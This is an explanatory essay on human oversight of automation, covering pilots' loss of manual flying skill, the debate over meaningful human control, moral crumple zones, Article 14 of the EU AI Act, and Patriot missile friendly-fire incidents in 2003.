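Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their skill by following along while the computer navigates, and lose it if they habitually drift off. That is plausible, but pilots who find the work difficult may be the ones who drift off, and 16 people are too few to separate the two explanations. No one tested these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft,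 so the experiment cannot show how much skill they lost or whether automation caused the loss.

### How well airline pilots fly by hand

Results are less reassuring when an examiner grades the flying. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 US airline pilots during their regular training. Without a briefing, they flew a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach. They had no autothrottle, flight director or map. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence.

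Every manoeuvre averaged below 4, from 3.2 for take-offs down to just under 2.4 for holding patterns. A grade of 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, so most of this flying was rough but not dangerous. Flying a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft follow while they wait, is partly a mental task. Pilots once worked it out on a notepad, but the flight management computer now does it for them. Its low score is what we would expect from Casner's results.

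All 30 pilots agreed that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach by raw data, though about half agreed only "somewhat". Most also agreed that their basic skills had declined. Gillen calls this a false sense of confidence. Pilots who overrate their flying have little reason to practise.

#### Comparing pilots who practise more and less

If practice preserves skill, pilots who land often should fly better by hand than those who seldom do. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two groups of pilots from a large European airline in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014). They chose the pilots at random and put the experiment on their duty rosters to keep confident pilots from volunteering, although volunteers did replace two captains who fell ill. The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings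 in the previous 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers had averaged 16.6.

Late at night, after a missed approach, each pilot lost the autopilot and flight director and had to land by hand, following the radio beams. Licensing rules allow a deviation of up to one dot on the cockpit scale. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded that limit, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flight hours, but this evidently did not make up for their lack of recent landings.

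But the groups differed in almost everything else. The captains were 20 years older on average, had left flight school two decades earlier and flew the much heavier Airbus A340, while the first officers flew the A320. The airline's last two simulator sessions had also emphasised decision-making for the captains and manual flying for the first officers. Haslbeck and colleagues deliberately chose two extreme groups so that any difference would be easy to see, but that choice also makes the difference hard to explain.

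*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) partly solves this problem with a larger experiment. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a similar approach, in four groups divided by rank (captain or first officer) and type of flying (long-haul or short-haul). Type of flying predicted accuracy best, and the long-haul pilots were less accurate. Rank and years of experience therefore do not explain the whole gap, although the long-haul and short-haul aircraft still differed.

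Gillen found no significant difference in the skills he tested between pilots of large and small airliners, even though pilots of small airliners make many more landings. He had only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, so he could easily have missed a real difference. It is also possible that landings with a flight director do little to preserve those skills.

#### What incident reports show

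Any decline in skill might show up on real flights. For his master's thesis, *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes (2011) searched NASA's database of voluntary incident reports for hand-flown "unstabilized" approaches, in which the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high close to the runway. He found 36 in 998 reports (3.6%) about traditional aircraft from 1993–94, and 30 in 930 reports (3.2%) about aircraft with advanced flight decks from 2009–10. The difference is not significant.

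This is weak evidence that skill has survived, and Puentes calls it inconclusive. The share is of reports, not flights, and pilots choose which events to report. He also had to discard reports that did not make clear who or what was flying. With so few cases, his test would usually have missed a one-third increase in the share. Still, the lack of a visible rise suggests that any loss of handling skill had not caused a large increase in bad approaches by 2010. Approach data are a poor guide to skill in rare emergencies, because a pilot can fly hundreds of normal approaches without having to diagnose anything.

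### What pilots say about their dependence

The *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), from the airlines' trade association IATA, surveyed 5,650 pilots and concluded that a significant number had lost some manual skill and had come to rely too much on automation. These are pilots' opinions of themselves, as in Gillen's study, and the survey did not test their flying.

The survey is more informative about why pilots don't practise flying by hand. Some airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing. Others allow manual flying, but managers deal strictly with any deviation, so pilots keep the autopilot on to avoid trouble. This gives pilots who are out of practice a good reason not to fly by hand. Automation is also compulsory above a certain height, so pilots cannot practise manual flying at high altitude and speed, and simulator sessions seldom cover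 it. The first officer of AirAsia 8501 had to fly by hand in these conditions when his autopilot disconnected at 32,000 feet.

Some pilots try to stay fit to take over from the automation. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one large airline, and 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Others deliberately chose simpler modes that demanded more of their attention, or read every mode change aloud. One described "treating the automation like a bad copilot". Many had developed these habits without help from their training. The habits are a kind of task tailoring, but Bhana did not test whether pilots who used them performed better.

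Pilots who fly by hand may also still rely on the computer for guidance. Most of Casner's pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but nearly always with the flight director on. With the flight director, the computer still sets the course, and the pilot follows it by keeping two bars centred on a display. She could practise manual control this way every day and still be unprepared to navigate without the computer.

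Pilots now in training seem to expect that they will be able to take over. Bender and Hayden (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, interviewed four instructors and seven trainees. The trainees felt ready to fly by hand when necessary, and six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation if it gave them difficulty. Disconnecting is often good advice, but the advice assumes that flying gets easier once the automation is off. For Casner's pilots, the hard part was keeping track of the flight without a computer. The instructors worried about students relying too heavily on automation and emphasised manual flying, so the trainees' confidence may be justified while their training is recent, but eleven interviews are not enough to show how long it will last.

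### Does more automation make failures worse?

A pilot can be slow to take over even if her skills haven't faded, because someone who has spent the last hour watching a machine may not know what it has been doing. Researchers study this in experiments by giving people different amounts of automation and then making it fail.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 such experiments and ranked the automation in each by how much of the work it took over, from collecting and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people performed better and generally had a lower workload as long as everything worked, but they performed worse when the automation failed, and they understood the situation less well. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the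 saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall".

The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For example, if a control-room computer highlights the three pumps most likely to be causing a pressure drop, the operator still has to think about the pumps to pick one. If the computer picks the pump itself, she can accept its choices without thinking about the pumps, and when it picks wrongly she has to diagnose the problem from scratch. This suggests that designers could keep much of the benefit of automation, with less risk, by leaving the decision to the operator.

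#### The objection from complex work

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned whether the trade-off linked to degree of automation applies outside the laboratory. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. The trade-off might be absent there because operators, unlike students who have just learned a computer task, work as a crew with written procedures, know their plant, and have many other sources of information when one automatic function fails.

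Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same journal that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation used and to how the researchers measured operators' awareness of the situation. They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, which is necessary to show a trade-off. They argued that the operators' own ratings gave some support for the effect, and that the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

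The reply shows why the lumberjack effect may still hold in complex work, but does not establish that it does. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in a laboratory will be the same size in a power station. It is safer for designers to assume the effect exists until a test with real operators and equipment shows otherwise, because such a test costs much less than an accident.

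This debate is also mostly about what happens within a single session, whereas the loss of skill that Casner and Gillen worried about takes months or years. A pilot may follow every step of a flight and yet no longer have the skill to fly it herself. Practice helps with that, but it does little for a pilot who has lost track of what the flight is doing, as Bainbridge saw when she wrote about operators who lacked a feel for the current state of the process.

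### Whether the lost skill is worth it

Automation can make flying safer even while it makes pilots worse at taking over. Suppose 100 in every million flights on an older aircraft need a difficult takeover, and crews fail in 5% of those, causing five accidents. A new system cuts the number of takeovers to 10, but crews get less practice and fail in 30% of them, causing three accidents.

This calculation assumes that the new system causes no failures of its own. If it adds another 10 difficult takeovers, for example through misunderstood modes or false sensor readings, the total rises to 20 and the number of accidents to six. The case for automation then depends on how often it causes problems as well as how often it prevents them.

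Puentes's reports give a rough idea of which errors automation prevents and which it introduces. Pilots of traditional aircraft lined up with the wrong runway or airport in at least 64 of 998 reports, while the 930 reports from advanced aircraft included nine cases of runway confusion. Moving-map displays probably account for much of the difference. But in 35 reports from the advanced aircraft, the automation surprised the crew or someone selected the wrong mode, and the approach went wrong. The two sets of reports are 16 years apart, so other changes in aviation may have contributed. Still, a large fall in one kind of error and the appearance of another is roughly what one would expect from automation.

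Lost skill is not acceptable just because there are fewer accidents overall. In the first version of the example, training that cut failures from 30% to 20% would prevent one more accident per million flights while keeping all of the automation. Whether airlines should pay for such training depends on how well it works.

### What practice can restore

Hand flying has the most support of any remedy. Short-haul pilots, who fly by hand more often, flew the raw-data approaches more accurately, and the 2014 German study cites earlier research by Ebbatson in which recent practice mattered more than career flight hours. Haslbeck and Hörmann therefore suggest giving long-haul crews special training or moving them between long-haul and short-haul routes more often. But airlines did not assign these pilots to routes at random, and none of the simulator studies compared pilots who were given extra practice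 with pilots who were not.

Casner and colleagues recommend practice without the flight director, because following its bars probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp. They also recommend more practice of mental skills, and cite evidence that computer-based simulators could maintain them. A pilot could rehearse a navigation problem on a desktop computer, which is far cheaper than an aircraft or a full simulator.

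The type of practice matters too. Seven of Casner's pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest this is because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those particular answers. An instructor could instead vary the fault without warning and grade whether the pilot checks a second instrument. All five pilots who omitted that check in the altimeter test had problems as a result.

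Operators can also practice their skills while using the automation. For example, when the computer calculates where to start a descent, a pilot can make her own rough estimate before looking at the screen. This exercises her arithmetic and keeps her aware of where she is, so it might help with both the gradual loss of skill and the lack of a current picture of the situation. It is hard to keep doing this when the computer is right every time. Casner and colleagues are unsure whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

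Practising manual flying on passenger flights carries a risk, because pilots will sometimes fly less accurately than the autopilot would. IATA advises them to consider weather, traffic, fatigue and workload first, and to agree when they will switch the automation back on. It asks airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions are suitable and to use flight data to find weaknesses without punishing anyone. If airlines do punish pilots, the other advice may achieve little, because a pilot who expects a reprimand for straying 300 feet will leave the autopilot on.

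An airline could test much of this at modest cost. It could randomly assign half of its long-haul pilots to a short extra session every few months, with unannounced faults and no flight director, and a year later test all the pilots on the same unfamiliar failure. The instructors should record when each pilot noticed the fault, identified it and responded, because a single pass mark would not show which of these the extra sessions had improved.

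## What makes human control meaningful

Practice can keep up an operator's skill, but skill alone doesn't show that she is really in control. The usual term for that kind of control, "meaningful human control", comes from a campaign about weapons.

### A promise that was too easy to keep

In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month by the British campaign group Article 36, objected that this promise needed a definition. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so even a weapon that picked its own targets would be under human control in some sense. The Ministry of Defence had already written that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that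 firing this way could be legal.

Article 36 asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements.

- Information. The operator and the planners know the target area, the purpose of the mission, why the system has suggested a particular object, and what the weapon will do there.
- Action. A person has to do something to start the attack.
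- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The word "individual" prevents one approval from covering a series of attacks that each need separate thought. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. But the three requirements do not specify how long the operator has to decide, so an operator with all the right information and ten seconds to read it would formally satisfy them. They also do not address what happens to her if she refuses.

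### Tracking and tracing

Five years after the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared, policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may be unable to respond in this way, because he can see that a stranger in the street needs help and recognise this as a reason to go outside, but still be unable to go.

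Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

- Tracking. The arrangement responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. If either had been different, it would have behaved differently.
- Tracing. At least one person among those who design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that other people may hold her responsible for them.

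Good results do not prove tracking. The paper describes software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and never got one wrong. It did this by detecting snow, which appeared in most of its training pictures of wolves. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

#### One approval, worked through

Suppose a benefits office uses software that compares claims with payroll records and recommends whose payments to stop. An officer must approve each recommendation. The software recommends stopping a man's payments because he seems to have a job, but the payroll record belongs to somebody else with the same name and date of birth.

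A test of tracking compares what happens to this man with what would happen if he really had the job. If the officer sees only the words "undeclared income" and two buttons, she will approve in both cases, and his payments will stop whether or not he is earning. If she can open the payroll record and see that the employer is 400 kilometres from his home, she has a reason to phone him, and he keeps his payments. The approval step is the same either way, but it makes the decision depend on the facts only when she can see the record.

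The decision also has to depend on the right reasons. Suppose the man does have a job but started yesterday and won't get paid for a month. The rules allow the officer to wait, but the software gives her no way to do so. Although the facts are correct, the arrangement fails to respond to a reason the rules recognise.

Tracing can fail even when everybody is competent. The software's developers know that it matches people only by name and date of birth, but consider this acceptable because an officer checks every case. The officers know they will have to answer for a wrongful decision, but believe the software has confirmed the person's identity. Nobody both understands the software's limits and expects to answer for a wrongful decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders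 feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. In the benefits office, a paragraph in the training manual explaining how the software matches people might be enough to fix the problem.

Under this theory, operators also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. By this standard, Boeing failed the Amsterdam crew, because neither its manuals nor its training explained which altimeter the autothrottle used.

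#### Control by somebody else

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control without an operator. If the benefits software matched people by a unique tax number, and the head of the office understood its remaining errors and took responsibility for them, the arrangement might meet both conditions without anyone approving individual cases. Changing a system's surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane.

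Control does not guarantee a good outcome, either. In another of their examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants to carry out an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she intends and she is plainly to blame, so both conditions for control hold.

The theory therefore covers whether any person controls the outcome, but not whether the officer does. Her own control matters a good deal to her if her name is on the decision.

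### Questions for the person who approves

Tracking is hard to inspect directly in a system. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, begin turning the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that either a person or a computer can drive. For someone who approves or supervises, five plainer questions address much of the same condition. The table applies them to the benefits officer.

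| Question | What an outsider can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have independent information? | Whether she can open the payroll record, and how often she does | Whether her second source is really separate from the first |
| Does she have enough time? | Minutes per case, and minutes a proper check takes | Which cases deserve a proper check |
| Is there a real alternative? | What happens to a case after she rejects the recommendation | Whether that result is acceptable |
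| Does the override work? | Whether a rejection keeps the payments going, and how quickly it takes effect | How much harm is tolerable before it does |
| Can she refuse without penalty? | Targets, appraisals and the later careers of officers who refuse | Whether a manager's displeasure counts as a penalty |

A second source of information is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. A letter from the tax office will not help the officer if the tax office took its figures from the same payroll file. The A320 near Perpignan had a similar problem, because ice had jammed two of its vanes at once.

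Time is the easiest to calculate. An officer who must decide 84 cases in a seven-hour day has five minutes per case. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can properly check 28 and has to approve or reject the other 56 without looking. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, complains that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

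An operator may have an alternative that is useless. If a rejected case goes back to the software, which makes the same recommendation a week later, the officer has only postponed the decision. The King Air crew had an alternative to Autoland, but it was risky.

The office can test the override by rejecting a trial case and checking whether the payment goes out. It should do this on both busy and quiet days. On Ethiopian 302, the hand wheel meant to replace the electric trim became much harder to turn as the aircraft sped up.

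Freedom to refuse is the hardest to establish from records. The office could compare the appraisals of officers who often refuse with those of officers who seldom do, but some frequent refusers may be worse at the job, and someone would have to read their cases to find out. A lack of refusals doesn't settle the question, because an officer who expects trouble for refusing will approve. Similarly, the pilots who kept the autopilot on to avoid a reprimand left no record of wanting to fly by hand.

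A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. An officer with good information, plenty of time and a supportive manager still has no control over the decision if her rejections have no effect in the software. The questions also leave out whether she has the skill to use what she is given, which long reliance on the software may weaken.

#### Measuring whether the approval matters

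An office that knows only how often officers override the software cannot tell whether they are reading the cases. An override rate of 2% is what one would expect from careful officers with excellent software, or from bored officers with bad software. To separate these, the office could plant recommendations that it knows to be wrong and calculate:

t = P(reject, given a wrong recommendation) − P(reject, given a right one)

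If t is 1, the officer rejects all the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. If t is 0, her decisions have nothing to do with whether the software is right.

Suppose two officers each receive 100 wrong recommendations and 2,000 right ones. The first rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 80 of the right ones, so t, the share of wrong recommendations rejected minus the share of right ones rejected, is 0.60 − 0.04, or 0.56. The second rejects 5 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones, so t is 0.05 − 0.05, or 0. The second officer's 105 overrides had no useful effect because the officer rejected wrong and right recommendations at the same 5% rate.

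The test has drawbacks. Somebody must intercept the planted cases before a real person loses money, and officers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual while it lasts. It is also not obvious how high t should be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, and a benefits office would have to consider how badly a wrongful decision would hurt a claimant and how soon anyone would correct it.

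The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on which recommendations are wrong. If a woman earned €20 over the limit in a single month, officers would disagree about whether stopping her payments was the right decision. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the benefit is for.

### Two readings of workarounds

Workarounds complicate this, because an operator may have little formal control but a good deal in practice. On one reading, workarounds show that people still direct the system. The pilot who enters a false tailwind gets the aircraft to descend where she wants. The Lufthansa crew had no switch to turn off a protection, so they stopped it by cutting off its data. This reading explains how people can work safely with badly designed automation.

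A person can do a great deal to a machine without directing it. Some Tesla drivers learned when to respond to an alert and looked away in between, so they controlled the alert but supervised the car less. On AirAsia 8501, whoever reset the breakers presumably wanted to clear a nuisance caution and had no wish to disconnect the autopilot.

The other reading is that a workaround shows formal control has failed and people have to improvise. This reading explains why hospitals with different staff develop similar ways around barcode checks, and why a pilot no longer needs to enter a false wind once she can ask the computer for an early descent.

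But this second reading is too broad, because not every departure is a symptom of a defect. Some people in a hurry bypass a check that works perfectly well. The law also lets pilots deviate from the rules in an emergency, because no designer can foresee every situation, so these deviations are part of how formal control is meant to work.

Both readings can be true of the same workaround, which may improve tracking while it damages tracing. Suppose the benefits officer suspects that the software has confused two men, but the screen has no option for "wrong person". She marks the claim "awaiting documents", which keeps the payments going for 30 days. Only her intervention makes the decision respond to the facts. However, the record shows a claimant who is late with his paperwork. The developers never hear of the mistake, and the colleague who inherits the case may stop the payments when no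 documents arrive.

She used a false entry to direct the outcome after the office's official means of directing it had failed. A "wrong person" button would let her do the same thing openly. The office is more likely to add one if she can admit to the false entry without being punished.

### The operator as a crumple zone

An operator who works around a system risks being blamed if something goes wrong, since investigators can more easily find the rule she broke than the design that led her to break it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that operators who had little control over the machine are also blamed. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

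One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. Because of misleading readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. The control room gave them no direct indication of the water levels they needed to know, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, but newspaper headlines blamed human error. Elish adds that workers had been instructed to cut corners when testing valves and documenting the tests. This was also a workaround, but it suited the managers, which neither interpretation above allows for.

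Elish also gives a structural reason why operators get blamed. Regulators certify an autopilot as a separate piece of equipment, which counts as working correctly if it disconnects when it should and gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes the problem, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Air France flight 447 is her example. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A typical news report stressed the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew those sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

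#### Objections to the idea

Operators sometimes had real control and used it badly. Elish herself says that the pilots of flight 447 could in theory have recovered easily while still above 30,000 feet. Her claim that the autopilot overrides anything an Airbus pilot does in normal law overstates what envelope protection does, and after the sensors froze, the pilots had more direct control than usual. Her concept is a good reason not to put all the blame on operators, but it doesn't help determine how much they deserve.

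The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 raises the same difficulty. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. But the safety driver was apparently streaming a television programme, so calling her a crumple zone could hide her own decisions, even though blaming her alone would hide Uber's.

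The evidence is also narrow. Elish studies a few famous accidents and how people, mainly in America, perceived them, and she says legal liability is outside her scope. Her own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and the story became public only after months of inquiries had identified the manufacturer's error. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which an operator visibly did something.

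On May 21, 2026, a French appeal court shifted blame for the crash of flight 447 away from the pilots by convicting Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The first court had acquitted them in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. The appeal judge said that the first court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

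The ruling shows that blame need not stay with the operator, but it took 17 years, which fits Elish's view that the nearest person takes the blame first. The word "solely" seems to shift too much blame away from the pilots, because one of them held the nose up in a stall.

An organisation can appear to satisfy the tracing condition but still create a crumple zone if it names someone accountable for each decision. That person expects the blame but may not understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this use of their idea. They say tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not just to find a culprit afterwards.

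### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has put a version of human control into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may come to rely on it too much
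- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

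None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, delayed their start for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 does not cover military systems, and it does not apply directly to cars or airliners, which have their own regulations.

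Article 14 covers the officer's information and her power to override fairly well. It explicitly names over-reliance as a danger, which few rules about human oversight of machines do. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects an officer who refuses. Article 14 requires that people be *able* to oversee the system, but a maker could supply a clear screen and a stop button to an office that gives its staff 40 seconds per decision.

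### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, of which 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten were about two disputed kinds of American software, which assess criminal defendants and families suspected of neglecting children. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI. Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition for important decisions if those decisions receive "meaningful human review".

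His first criticism is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these rules ask of them. The second follows from it. If a law permits a flawed algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, and the person cannot, the law makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safe. Officials and vendors can then blame the overseer for the algorithm's mistakes. This is close to Elish's argument, except that here a regulation helps create the crumple zone.

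Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. He does not want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone, but he would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

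#### What a defender can say

The harm an oversight rule does depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the benefits software makes 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 500 are wrong, and officers catch 100 of those. If the office would have used the software anyway, the rule spares 100 people. If the office got permission only because it promised human oversight, the rule has led to 400 wrongful decisions. Green worries about the second case, and Washington's law seems to fit it, because the review is a condition of the permission. But even then, officers working without software might have made 600 wrong decisions. Green cites evidence that algorithms can be more accurate than public servants, but he also finds that many of those in use have had high error rates.

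European law is also harder to satisfy with a token human than it once seemed. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which appeared to let an organisation avoid the restriction by having a person click to approve each decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could count as an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The AI Act requires human oversight under Article 14 in addition to data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, so a maker cannot lawfully offer oversight as a substitute for a system that works.

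The best reply to Green is therefore to keep requiring human oversight but insist on proof that it works, for example by testing it with planted errors like those described above. Green also asks for such evidence, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about what to do when it is missing. He would not allow the algorithm, whereas a defender of the requirement would first ask how many mistakes the office makes without it. Green's answer seems better where a mistake could leave someone without money for food, since the agency can run the test much more easily than the claimant can prove that the software was wrong.

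Human involvement can do more than prevent errors. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgement about an individual's circumstances, which a score for caught errors doesn't measure. But an approval step may be a poor way to provide that judgement. A man who has lost his payments because he shares a name with someone else needs to reach an official who will listen to him and can restart the payments, whether or not another official approved the decision to stop them.

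## Decision authority in weapon crews

An air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, and it cannot undo the decision if it fires on the wrong aircraft. Armed forces have relied on automation in air defence for decades, so accidents there are some of the best evidence of how much authority a crew keeps when software finds the target.

### From radar contact to launch

An air-defence battery consists of radars, launchers and a control station. In the American Patriot system, which entered service in the 1980s, two operators work in the control station, the only part of the battery under direct human control. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes roughly five steps between a radar contact and a launch in such systems.

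- Detection. A search radar picks up an object, and the computer calculates its speed and path.
- Classification. Software compares the object's flight with stored profiles and labels it as an aircraft or a type of missile. A separate device, identification friend or foe (IFF), sends out a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
- Recommendation. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them and shows the crew which to engage first.
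- Approval. The crew consult their rules of engagement, the orders that say when they may fire, and then authorise the launch or hold fire.
- Firing. The control station picks a launcher and sends the missile its data.

In manual and semi-automatic modes, the system cannot fire until someone approves. In automatic mode, it can fire by itself within limits people have set, and the operator can only stop it.

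The time an operator has to decide depends heavily on the speed of the threat. If a radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 50 seconds at 300 metres per second and in about 17 at 900. If the battery takes 6 seconds to respond and its interceptor takes another 5 to reach the missile, tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's decision time by 85%, from 39 seconds to about 6.

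### The Tornado

In March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its pilot and navigator. The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

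The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals, coming straight at them. The object was actually the Tornado, descending towards its base at about 18,000 feet. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no answer. Their rules allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they fired.

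They could verify very little in that minute.

- The Tornado's IFF was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery could send the encrypted query but not the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. (If the power failure disabled the whole device, the codes would not have helped.)
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link of their own to show them what else was in the air.
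- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The crew had trained on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to false alarms.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, and the machine did not prevent them from doing so. But they had almost no independent information, and if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed them. Their training also encouraged them to fire. The Ministry of Defence says Patriot crews learn "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

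If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew launched the missile themselves, so if they had frozen, the Tornado would probably have landed. What happens if nobody acts therefore matters even under time pressure, as it does for pilots. This is a problem for Bode and Watts's argument that time pressure can erase the difference between approving a launch and vetoing one, because an operator with seconds to approve in effect has only a short time to object.

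The inquiry also blamed decisions other people had made much earlier. Planners had written the return routes without considering where the batteries were, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. The inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and giving aircrews a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either measure might have saved the Tornado without changing anything in the Patriot control station.

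### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, another Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him and destroyed the battery. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

Less official evidence is public about what the crew saw in the F/A-18 case. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a second-hand account in *Army of None* (2018). He says the system wrongly showed a ballistic missile, and the crew received an order to bring their launchers to "ready". Their system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this is right, the officer who gave the order meant to prepare for a launch and caused one instead, which is a mode error like the one on Asiana flight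 214.

A legal requirement for a human decision may guarantee little. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system uses lethal force, but according to Bode and Watts, nobody has defined the phrase, so readying a launcher might count. They quote Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, who says in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the requirement can amount to little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

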